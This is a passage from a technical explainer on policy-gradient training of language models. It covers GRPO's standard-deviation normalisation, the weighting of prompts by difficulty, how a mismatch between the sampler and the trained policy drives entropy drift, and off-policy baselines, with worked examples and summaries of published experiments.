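For ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, the effect of dividing by σ follows from a short calculation. Let s₊ be the average score of the k right answers in a group and s₋ the average score of the wrong ones. Right answers have an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ and wrong ones −μ/σ, and they make up shares μ and 1 − μ of the group. The group's update is therefore

g = μ (1 − μ)/σ × s₊ − (1 − μ) μ/σ × s₋

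and since μ(1 − μ) = σ², this is

g = σ (s₊ − s₋)

Bay and Yearick (2026) call this the group-standard-deviation identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. It holds for mixed groups of any size and for any model. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. Going from one right answer in eight to four raises σ² from 0.109 to 0.25, a factor of 2.3, but raises σ only from 0.331 to 0.5, a factor of 1.5.

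In the two-action problem, the scores are 1 − p and −p, so s₊ − s₋ is always 1. Every mixed group raises θ by the step size times σ, and a unanimous group leaves θ unchanged.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, which is literally true only when the difference s₊ − s₋ has a fixed length, as it does with two actions. In a large model, the scores of different answers may be close to perpendicular. If they are also similar in length, every mixed group's update has about the same length whatever k is, because GRPO's squared advantages average to 1. When σ is small, either s₊ or s₋ is an average over few answers, and the extra noise lengthens s₊ − s₋ enough to make up for the smaller σ. So σ measures the strength of the signal in a group's update, but because of noise, the update's total length may not reflect that strength.

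The identity also shows why the division can't turn a prompt's expected update in a new direction. Let S₊ and S₋ be the average scores of all the right and wrong answers the policy might give. Scores average to zero under the policy, so

p S₊ + (1 − p) S₋ = 0

The gradient of the success rate, ∇p, equals p S₊. Together the two equations give

S₊ − S₋ = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

Whatever the number of right answers, s₊ is S₊ on average and s₋ is S₋ on average, so the expected GRPO update is ∇p multiplied by a positive number. S₊ and S₋ point in opposite directions, so any scheme that gives right answers positive weights and wrong ones negative weights, including HA-DW, has an expected update in the direction of ∇p, even if the weights depend on the group's results. The schemes differ in their noise and in how strongly they train on one prompt compared with another. Because prompts share the model's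 parameters, changing the relative strength of training across prompts can change the direction of the total update.

### Partial credit

With more than two reward levels, σ depends on which rewards a group contains, and dividing by it can change the direction of the expected update for a single prompt. In a group of two, for example, if the rewards differ at all, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1.

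In the three-action problem, X, Y and Z pay 1, 0.7 and 0. With equal probabilities, groups of two and a step size of 1, the average changes in their logits are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average only | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| Group average and division by σ | +0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |

Y is better than average, but it beats Z as often as it loses to X, so the divided update ignores it.

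The division can make GRPO favour a worse action when rewards are random. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.3, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The risky action has the higher average reward, 0.4 against 0.3, but it gets the lower reward in 60% of direct comparisons. GRPO with groups of two therefore moves towards the safe action. With very large groups, σ barely varies between groups, so GRPO moves towards the risky action.

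### From the success rate to its arcsine

Going back to right-or-wrong rewards, we can ask which objective GRPO climbs once its prompts have different weights. In a very large group, μ is close to p and σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update on a prompt is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) showed in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that GRPO with large groups in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, while RLOO maximises the average of p. Statisticians have long used this arcsine transformation to make the sampling noise of a proportion roughly the same at every p.

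Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, but before then a change in the weights can raise one and lower the other. For example, a change might raise one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% and lower another's from 50% to 47%. Average accuracy falls, but the arcsine objective rises because the first prompt adds about 0.083 to it and the second subtracts only 0.060.

This preference is much weaker in groups of practical size. The table gives the factor by which the expected update multiplies ∇p. The factor is the same for p and 1 − p, so the row for 0.05 also applies to 0.95.

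| Success rate p | No division, G = 8 | Division, G = 8 | Division, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2 |

In a very large group, the factor grows without limit as p approaches 0. In a group of eight, it can't exceed √7 (about 2.65), the advantage of a single right answer among seven wrong ones, because a right answer always makes up at least one eighth of its group, however small p is. For a group of G answers, the limit is √(G − 1). For groups of two or three, the factor is the same at every p, so the division doesn't change the balance between prompts.

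Bay and Yearick give an approximation for this shortfall. On a prompt with success rate p, a group of G answers achieves about

1 − 1 / (8Gp(1 − p))

of the large-group update. The approximation is good near p = 0.5, where it gives 94% for groups of eight and the exact figure is 93%. At p = 0.05 it gives 67% and the exact figure is 54%. They turn it into a rule for choosing the group size: reaching 95% takes 11 answers at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05. But that is worth paying for only if the arcsine is the objective a developer wants. A smaller group falls short of it by staying closer to plain accuracy.

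∇p is also small for the extreme prompts, so a high weight on it doesn't mean that they dominate training. In the two-action problem with groups of eight, the average update to θ is about four times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.05 with the division, and a little over five times as large without it.

### Other ways to weight prompts

Thrampoulidis and colleagues generalise the result to maximising some function F(p) in place of p. The program multiplies the RLOO advantages by the derivative F′(p), estimated from the group. Several published methods then differ only in this derivative. The table gives their weights on ∇p for very large groups.

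| Method | Objective for each prompt | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| GRPO multiplied by 1 − p | arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)) | 4.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Division by the group average | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Training for pass@8 | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 5.6 | 0.06 | Almost 0 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation favours nearly solved prompts as much as hard ones, so a developer who wants the model to work on hard prompts has better options. The method in the third row removes most of the extra weight on easy prompts. The method in the last row suits a user who will sample eight answers and needs one of them to be right.

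The best weighting may also change during training. Decugis and colleagues built FADE, which adjusts the weights according to the model's entropy and success rates. With FADE, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its highest single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps sooner than with the best fixed scheme, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 2,000 steps sooner. FADE also shifts the balance between rewards and penalties, so the difficulty weights may not account for the whole speedup.

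### Groups with no signal

A group is unanimous with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, the expected share of unanimous groups is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 66% at p = 0.05. When prompts differ in difficulty, the average share is at least as high as the formula gives for the average success rate, because the curve bends upwards. Hou's model started with a success rate of 21% on its training task. If every question had been equally hard, about 15% of groups would have been unanimous. In the first batches of two runs, the actual shares were 28% and 56%.

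DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling to fill each batch with mixed groups. It samples more groups than it needs and discards the unanimous ones, in which every response gets the same reward. The discarded groups would have produced no update, so replacing them increases the number of useful groups in each step.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much this matters using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%.

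| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

They checked the formula by drawing small groups from the recorded attempts, which gave 43% for groups of eight. They also conclude that the 11.2% of problems that the model always solved or always failed in those attempts would give no learning signal at any group size. That is too pessimistic for some of them, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing 64 times in a row.

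Bay and Yearick used the same data to measure how far the division shifts training towards very hard and very easy problems. With very large groups, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total push without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

In the simulation, each of 6,000 prompts was a separate two-action problem, with a starting success rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 without the division. Resampling every unanimous group was fastest but required 3.5 times as many samples. Some of GRPO's lead may come from larger steps, since with groups of eight the division multiplies the average update by at least 2.1 on every prompt. The prompts also shared no weights, so improving one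 could not make another worse, and the simulation could not show the conflict between the two objectives.

### The case for dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first criticised the division by the standard deviation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They pointed out that reinforcement learning programs usually normalise advantages over a whole batch, which treats all prompts alike, whereas normalising within each group gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. They called this a "question-level difficulty bias". Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out both the division by σ and GRPO's division of each answer's update by the answer's length.

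The Dr. GRPO paper compares the method with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO kept the length under control, especially for wrong answers, with similar accuracy. However, we can learn little from this comparison about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO removes both that division and the division by answer length. Removing the division by length directly explains the shorter wrong answers, since that division had reduced the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer.

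Hou separated the two changes in experiments that trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with eight answers per group. One variant removed only the division by length, and Dr. GRPO also removed the division by the standard deviation. A third divided by the group average, and a fourth reinforced only above-average answers. After 80 steps, the four variants' mean accuracies over two random seeds ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while the two seeds of a single variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, and the reference run with standard GRPO scored 52.6%.

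Two seeds can't establish Dr. GRPO's lead of 0.3 to 1.8 points, and the theory predicts only that the two methods optimize different objectives, although Hou writes that the derivations predict the small lead. The calculation for groups of eight would suggest a small effect, since dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of any two prompts by at most 43%. Adam largely cancels the increase in step size that all prompts share.

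### The case for keeping it

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose the step size for each prompt. A long step is safe where the gradient changes slowly. The paper proves that the rate at which a prompt's gradient changes, its curvature, is at most a constant times the variance of its reward, p(1 − p). In the two-action problem, for example, the gradient is p(1 − p), and its derivative, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), is small when p is near 0 or 1. So a learner can take longer steps on very hard and very easy prompts.

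A common rule makes the step size inversely proportional to the curvature, which would suggest dividing by the variance σ² instead of σ. In the two-action problem, that would give the natural policy gradient, with its large steps on rare actions. But a large step can move the policy out of the region where the curvature is low. Ge and colleagues show that over a suitable distance the curvature is at most proportional to σ, which supports dividing by σ. For two actions, GRPO with large groups is therefore halfway between the ordinary and the natural gradient.

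The convergence theorem assumes exact gradients, one right answer per prompt and prompts that don't interfere with one another. Its upper bound on the remaining gradient for GRPO is the bound for REINFORCE multiplied by 2.5 times the average σ, so GRPO has the smaller bound when the average σ is below 0.4. If all prompts are equally difficult, this means a success rate below 20% or above 80%. These are also the prompts on which GRPO takes a longer step than REINFORCE at the theorem's step sizes. A smaller bound doesn't prove faster learning, because either method may do better than its bound.

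In language models, curvature and reward variance were moderately correlated (0.41) at the same point in training. The gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular at the start but overlapped more later, which weakens the assumption that prompts don't interfere with each other.

Ge and colleagues then compared three rules that all subtract the group average. The first divides the result by the group's standard deviation, the second divides it by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, and the third does not divide it.

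| Model and training problems | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | Group σ best: by step 300, ahead of no division by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, harder MATH problems | Group σ best on held-out AMC problems, then batch-wide, then no division |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all MATH levels, mostly solved already | No clear difference over three seeds |

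The second row comes from a single seed. Batch-wide division also beat no division there, although it only scales the whole batch by one number, and AdamW cancels most of that scaling. That gap may therefore indicate how much single runs vary.

The first row seems to contradict Hou's result for a model of similar size on the same kind of problem. This may be because Hou's comparison stopped at step 80. In Ge and colleagues' runs, the three rules gave overlapping results for the first 100 steps and separated between steps 100 and 300, when success rates had spread out. The two studies used different models and settings, so their steps aren't strictly comparable, but running Hou's experiment for longer could show whether timing explains the difference.

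A fourth method, IS-GRPO, did best on the mostly solved problems. It chooses each prompt with a probability proportional to a running estimate of its σ and still divides the update by σ. The two factors cancel in expectation, so IS-GRPO keeps GRPO's step sizes on each chosen prompt but optimizes plain accuracy, as Dr. GRPO does. It also stops drawing prompts that the model already solves every time. Its lead on these problems therefore can't come from the arcsine objective, and a likelier source is the samples it saves on groups whose answers would all have received the same reward.

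## What happens when the samples do not come from the policy being trained?

The baseline no longer drops out of the average update. Lowering it pulls the policy towards the distribution that produced the samples, and raising it pushes the policy away. This effect arises by accident in some language-model training, where it can determine whether entropy collapses or explodes, while other methods use the pull on purpose.

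### The baseline as a pull towards the sampler

Let μ be the sampler, the distribution that the actions really come from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy is from it:

KL(μ‖π) = Σ_a μ(a) log(μ(a)/π(a))

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If μ stays fixed while the learner changes π, only the log π(a) terms move, so

∇KL(μ‖π) = −Σ_a μ(a) ∇ log π(a)

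Adding a constant c to every advantage adds c ∇ log π(a) to each update. Averaged over actions drawn from μ, that comes to

c Σ_a μ(a) ∇ log π(a) = −c ∇KL(μ‖π)

Adding c is the same as lowering the baseline by c. A positive c therefore shrinks the divergence, and a negative c enlarges it. When μ equals π, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so c does not change the expected update, as in the usual theorem. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove this for language models in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* and trace the idea to work from 2016.

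For a softmax over logits, the extra change in the logit of action a is αc(μ(a) − π(a)). In the two-action problem, a learner at p = 0.2 that sampled B half the time had an average change of 0.4 − 0.3b. The 0.3 is μ(a) − π(a), or 0.5 − 0.2.

### Cutting off the rarest action

Suppose the policy gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler never draws Z. It rescales the other two to 2/3 and 1/3. With rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a step size of 1, the average changes in the logits are:

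| Sampler | Baseline | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | Any | +0.114 | −0.033 | −0.081 |
| Z cut off | 0 | +0.127 | −0.037 | −0.090 |
| Z cut off | 0.9 | +0.067 | −0.067 | 0 |
| Z cut off | 2 | −0.007 | −0.103 | +0.110 |

With b = 0, leaving out the samples of Z does no harm here. Z has a reward of 0, so its samples would have produced no update anyway, and the average update is 1/0.9 times the true gradient. With b = 2, the learner penalises X and Y whenever it samples them, and much of the probability they lose goes to Z. On-policy, samples of Z would push its probability back down, but here those samples are missing, so Z gains the most probability even though it is the worst action.

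The constant also changes the entropy. One average update lowers it from 0.898 to 0.872 if every advantage is +1, and raises it to 0.924 if every advantage is −1.

### How mismatch arises in language models

Programs that generate text often don't sample from the model's full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both discard unlikely tokens, as the cut in the example did. A program can also divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. There is no mismatch if the learner computes its gradient for the same altered distribution, but there is one if it uses the full softmax at temperature 1.

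Old samples have the same effect. Large systems often generate answers on some machines while others update the model, so the answers come from a slightly earlier policy. A positive constant then pulls the model back towards that earlier policy. *ASymPO* (2026), a paper on this kind of asynchronous training, raises a related problem. It argues that right and wrong answers can enter the loss at different scales, so advantages that add up to zero no longer balance.

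*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveys how common the mismatch is in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as checked mathematics answers. Wang, Steeves and Liu read the code of 19 training programs and collected 123 reports and recipes. After excluding entries collected specifically because of their truncating defaults, they found 55 that disclosed how they sampled during training, and seven of those (13%) left a mismatch uncorrected. Another 50, including most reports on large models, didn't disclose their sampling method, so the 13% rate is weak evidence about commercial training.

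### The sign law

On-policy, the quantity Φ that governs the first-order change in entropy averages to zero, so a constant added to every advantage has no average effect on entropy. Under another sampler it averages to

δ(μ) = Σ_a μ(a) Φ(a)

and the constant changes entropy by about −αcδ(μ). Wang and colleagues call δ the sharpness gap. In the example with Z cut off it is 0.0265, which matches the changes in entropy above.

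A sampler is sharper than the policy if the ratio μ(a)/π(a) is never lower for a more probable token than for a less probable one, and flatter if the ratio is never higher for the more probable token. They prove that, for any non-uniform policy that gives every token some probability, δ is positive for every sharper sampler and negative for every flatter one, unless the sampler equals the policy.

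| Sampler | Positive constant (lower baseline) | Negative constant (higher baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper: top-k, top-p, temperature below 1 | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Flatter: temperature above 1 | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Moving towards a more concentrated distribution should concentrate the policy, but this needs a proof because Φ doesn't fall steadily as tokens get rarer. It is most negative for moderately rare tokens and closer to zero for extremely rare ones. The proof first shows that, under truncation, the kept tokens always have a higher average Φ than the discarded ones. Any sharper sampler is a weighted mixture of truncations, and δ is linear in the sampler, so δ has the same sign for any sharper sampler as it does for truncation.

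Sampling at a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and truncation sharpens it, so their combined effect depends on the policy. The effect of stale samples can also have either sign, since an older policy may be more or less concentrated than the current one.

### Why group advantages still contain a constant

In GRPO the advantages in each group add up to zero, so there seems to be no constant left for the sampler to act on. But many programs give every *token* the same weight, and a long answer has more tokens than a short one. The constant that matters is the average advantage per token, which Wang and colleagues call the net advantage:

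N = Σ_i L_i A_i / Σ_i L_i

where L_i is the length of answer i. With the group average as baseline, N equals the covariance between reward and length, divided by the average length. If wrong answers tend to be longer, N is negative.

How answers that hit the length limit are handled can reverse it. For example, a group might have two right answers and one wrong answer, each 500 tokens long, and a fourth answer that the program cut off at 2,000 tokens.

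| Treatment of the cut-off answer | Baseline | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Count it as zero in the average, then leave it out of the update | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| Leave it out of both | 0.67 | 0 |
| Count it as wrong and weight the average by length | 0.29 | 0 |

The second row shows a common practice called masking. The cut-off answer lowers the baseline, which raises the advantage of every other answer, but the update leaves out the cut-off answer's own penalty. The zero in the third row depends on the other answers having equal lengths. The last row uses OPO's length-weighted baseline, which makes N zero in every group.

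Under top-k or top-p sampling, masking tends to lower entropy and counting the answer as wrong tends to raise it, although both look like mere implementation details.

Setting the net advantage N to zero removes only part of the effect. Wrong answers often pass through stretches where the model is unsure of the next token. In those stretches, the sampler discards more probability and the sharpness gap is larger, so negative advantages tend to fall where the push is stronger, and entropy rises even at N = 0. In three batches from a 9-billion-parameter model, the net advantage accounted for 66–78% of the total drift when over-length answers counted as wrong.

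The push also reinforces itself, because top-k sampling discards more probability as entropy rises, which strengthens the push. Wang and colleagues solve a simplified case in which the kept tokens all share one logit and the discarded tokens another. The discarded share of probability, x, then changes at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x), so it grows nearly four times as fast at 6% as at 3%. When the push is in the opposite direction, it weakens as x shrinks, so x falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Top-p sampling limits this effect somewhat because it can never discard more than 1 − p of the probability.

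### Fifteen steps with a small model

The main experiments trained Qwen3.5-2B on MATH problems with groups of eight, one update per batch and a limit of 2,048 tokens. About 30% of answers hit the limit. The truncated sampler applied top-k 20, then top-p 0.95. Entropy started at about 0.30. The table gives its average change per step, in thousandths, over 15 steps and three seeds.

| Sampling | Masking (N = +0.30) | Length-weighted baseline (N = 0) | Failing (N = −0.08) |
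|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | −9.4 | +2.4 | +11.9 |
| Exact | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Truncated, learner corrected | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

With truncation, the order matches the sign law's prediction, and the small rise at N = 0 is consistent with the extra push on uncertain stretches. With exact sampling, masking and failing gave almost the same results.

Two further tests strongly support the explanation. In the first, Wang and colleagues started from the failing rule and added different constants to each group's advantages, changing nothing else. The entropy trend was linear in N under truncated sampling and flat under exact sampling. In the second, they sampled at a temperature of 1.2 without truncation, the only flatter sampler they tried. The order of the two rules reversed in all three seeds, with masking raising entropy by 21.5 thousandths per step and failing lowering it by 11.6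 thousandths.

The size of the entropy change is less predictable than its sign. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from a different model family, showed the same signs and a similar calculated drift, but its entropy changed only about an eighth as much.

### Why importance weights fail, and what works

Importance weighting restores the baseline theorem if the sampler can draw every action, but truncation stops it from drawing some of them. Every kept token has the same ratio of policy probability to sampler probability, which equals the total probability of the kept set. In the example with Z cut off, X and Y both have a ratio of 0.9. Multiplying by this ratio makes the drift 10% smaller but does not change its direction, because reweighting X and Y cannot replace the missing samples of Z. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, the kept tokens averaged 99% of the probability, so the correction had almost no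 effect.

The table shows how much of the gap between masking and failing remained under each change.

| Change | Gap remaining |
|---|---|
| Exact sampling | −3% |
| Learner computes probabilities over the kept tokens only | −4% |
| Learner applies the sampling temperature (tested at 0.7) | 2% |
| Importance weights for each token | 98% |
| The same weights inside PPO's clipped objective | 103% |
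| Four clipped updates per batch | About 700% |

The second row, renormalisation, makes the learner's distribution equal to the sampler's, so the samples are on-policy again, though for the truncated policy. For truncated sampling, it is mathematically the same as score centring, a method from Marek and Ryabinin (2026) that subtracts the sampler's average score from every score.

The last row shows the sevenfold amplification. If each update had the same effect, making four instead of one would account for a factor of four, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 per update. Nearly all of the increase came from the failing rule, whose entropy rise went from 12 to about 132 thousandths per batch, while the entropy change under masking only went from −9 to about −15. A self-reinforcing push would produce this imbalance, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

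Clipping can also act like a sampler mismatch. When it discards the updates on some tokens, the constant affects only the remaining tokens, as if the sampler had never drawn the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why reward-only and penalty-only training affect entropy so differently when programs reuse each batch. In their runs with exact sampling, four clipped updates left only 1% of the amplified gap, so clipping had little effect there without truncation.

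Importance weights work for stale samples because an older softmax policy still gives every token some probability. In a small simulation, clipped importance ratios removed the drift caused by samples up to 32 updates old. When the sampler also truncated the token distribution, the drift caused by truncation remained.

### A hundred steps

Longer runs of the same model show that the length-weighted baseline is not an adequate fix, although it looks like one in the 15-step runs. Accuracy on held-out problems started at 44–47%.

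| Rule | Entropy at the end | Held-out accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Failing, stopped at step 50 | 4.4–5.5 | 0% |
| Length-weighted baseline | 4.5–6.5 | 22% |
| Masking | 0.07 | 65% |
| Gap-weighted baseline | 0.20–0.29 | 69% |
| One constant per batch, recalculated each step | 0.14–0.20 | 70% |
| Renormalised learner | 0.21–0.26 | 69% |
| Length-weighted baseline, exact sampling | 0.22–0.26 | 70% |

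The length-weighted baseline delayed the explosion by 17 or 18 steps but did not prevent it. The gap-weighted baseline also takes a weighted average of the group's rewards, but it gives more weight to answers that passed through positions with a large sharpness gap, which cancels the whole first-order drift instead of just the part due to N. The per-batch constant does the same for the batch as a whole. A fixed constant of +0.13 worked too, but +0.05 held entropy down for only about 40 steps. Finding a fixed constant that works would take trial and error.

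### A larger model, and other evidence

Wang and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model for ten steps with four seeds. They started from a checkpoint that had 20 steps of uncorrected training and a held-out accuracy of 78.7%.

| Sampling during training | Baseline | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | Group average | 75.3% |
| Truncated | Length-weighted | 83.5% |
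| Truncated, learner renormalised | Group average | 84.2% |
| Exact | Group average | 84.0% |
| Exact | Length-weighted | 84.2% |

The length-weighted baseline produced an 8.2-point gain that appeared in every seed, but the same change made no difference under exact sampling. An 8-point gain should not be expected in general, because the starting checkpoint had already drifted and part of the gain may be recovery from damage that would not occur in a clean run. The ten-step runs were also too short to show whether the length-weighted baseline fails later at this model size, as it did in the smaller model.

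The paper is a preprint dated 30 October 2026, and most of the evidence for the sign law is its own. It also cites a consistent result from contributors to TRL, Hugging Face's training library, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. Entropy ended at 3.63 with top-k and top-p truncation, 0.69 without top-p truncation, and 0.54 with truncation and renormalisation. The run that ended at 3.63 already used importance weights. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. The KL identity underlying the sign law is better established, since several groups derived it independently of these experiments.

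### Lowering the baseline on purpose

If the baseline controls how strongly the learner is pulled towards the policy that produced the samples, a developer who must train on old samples or samples from another policy can tune it. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) do so in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, using plain REINFORCE without importance weights. They reason that a learner gains little from another policy's mistakes, which it might never have made, so the baseline should be low to give successes more weight.

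Their theorem describes where the learner ends up if the sampler never changes, each action has its own logit and the updates follow their exact average. Let V be the sampler's average reward. For any b below V, the policy converges to

π*(a) = max(0, μ(a)(r(a) − b) − τ) / (V − b)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The starting policy doesn't matter.

If the sampler draws X, Y and Z with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and their rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, the sampler's average reward is 0.52.

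| Baseline | Final probabilities of X, Y and Z | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.13, 0.67, 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.19, 0.81, 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.11, 0.89, 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.70 |

The learned policy in every row improves on the sampler, as the theorem guarantees for b below V. But at b = 0.4, the learned policy no longer chooses X, the best action. X has a higher reward than Y, but the sampler draws Y six times as often, and with a high baseline this difference in frequency outweighs the difference in reward.

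Now let the resulting policy become the next sampler and repeat. With b = 0, the odds of X against Y grow by a factor of 1.43 per round, and the learner converges to X. With b = −1 they grow by only 1.18, so excessive caution costs time. With b = 0.4 the learner is stuck, because the new sampler never draws X. (In practice a round has a limited number of updates, so actions become rare before they vanish. More updates per round call for a lower baseline.)

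Once b reaches V, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy generally collapses onto a single action. When b is above V, which action that is can depend on the starting policy. With b = 1 in this example, a policy that starts close enough to always choosing Z will keep choosing it, even though Z gives no reward.

This collapse is consistent with the sign law, under which a high baseline raises entropy when the sampler truncates, because the samplers differ. Here μ is fixed and draws every action, and moving far enough away from it leaves little or no probability on most of them. A truncated sampler changes with the policy and always leaves out the unlikely tokens, so moving away from it shifts probability to those tokens.

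Arnal and colleagues report that experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model support the low baseline. An outside comparison, in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), gave more mixed results. In one off-policy setting, Arnal and colleagues' method, asymmetric REINFORCE, averaged 48.4% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 but lower on AMC23 and both years of the AIME, including 14.2% against 18.5% on AIME 2025. Decugis and colleagues write the method with a small constant that raises the baseline, whereas Arnal and colleagues advise lowering it.

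### A reason for caution

Lowering the baseline below the group average by a fixed amount adds a term to the usual update, equal to that amount times the gradient for imitating all the samples, good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets this term as regularisation that keeps the model close to an older version of itself.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give that term a deeper justification. A learner with a fixed set of samples can easily overestimate actions that the samples hardly cover, because nothing in the data contradicts the overestimate. The standard remedy is pessimism, which judges each policy by the least favourable reward function that fits the data. Cao, Yuan and Xie show that, under certain conditions, the shifted baseline solves the same problem as an explicitly pessimistic method.

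The shift reduces what the data must cover. With the plain group average, the guarantee requires samples that cover every policy the learner might consider. With the shift, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the samples cover well. Less caution is needed with more prompts, so the right shift in the theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

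Their method differs slightly from the one Arnal and colleagues tested. It includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the proof depends on that penalty. Cao and colleagues prove that with neither this penalty nor importance weights for whole answers, the update generally changes the policy even when it is already the best one.

### Fading out the wrong answers

A low baseline keeps training stable by discarding much of what the policy could learn from wrong answers. Le Roux and colleagues keep the wrong answers and limit the harm they can do. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, and the samples are fixed. Plain REINFORCE then lowers the log-probability of every wrong answer in the data indefinitely, because a log-probability has no lower bound. On-policy training avoids this because an answer that has become unlikely is rarely sampled again.

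Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE gives each right answer its full weight and multiplies each wrong one by π/μ, capped at 1, so the penalty on a wrong answer fades as that answer becomes less likely. In an experiment training Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with 16 sampled solutions per question, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs didn't contain an answer in the required form. The tapered version kept improving and clearly beat training on right answers alone.

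With that protection in place, the best baseline was high. A baseline of b gives right answers a weight of 1 − b and wrong ones 1 + b, so it changes the effective mix of the data. Accuracy peaked when right answers made up 10–20% of the total weight. For a dataset that was half right and half wrong, this means a b between 0.6 and 0.8, well above the average reward of 0. The advice to keep the baseline low therefore applies to methods that do not limit the penalties. Part of the gain may come from the extra weight a higher baseline puts on hard questions, where most of the wrong answers are.

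Capping the ratio changes what a baseline does to the policy's spread as well. If a program multiplies every update, for right and wrong answers alike, by π/μ capped at 1, the weights are exact for actions that have become less likely than under the sampler and too small for those that have become more likely. The baseline then contributes, on average,

b Σ_a max(0, π(a) − μ(a)) ∇ log π(a)

A positive baseline b reinforces actions that the policy already favours more than the sampler did, regardless of their reward. If the sampler draws X, Y and Z equally often and the policy now gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a baseline of 1 adds 0.107 to X's logit and subtracts 0.080 from Y's and 0.027 from Z's. A negative baseline does the reverse and weakens those preferences. In the on-policy bandit runs, by contrast, low baselines made learners commit early and high baselines kept them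 exploring.
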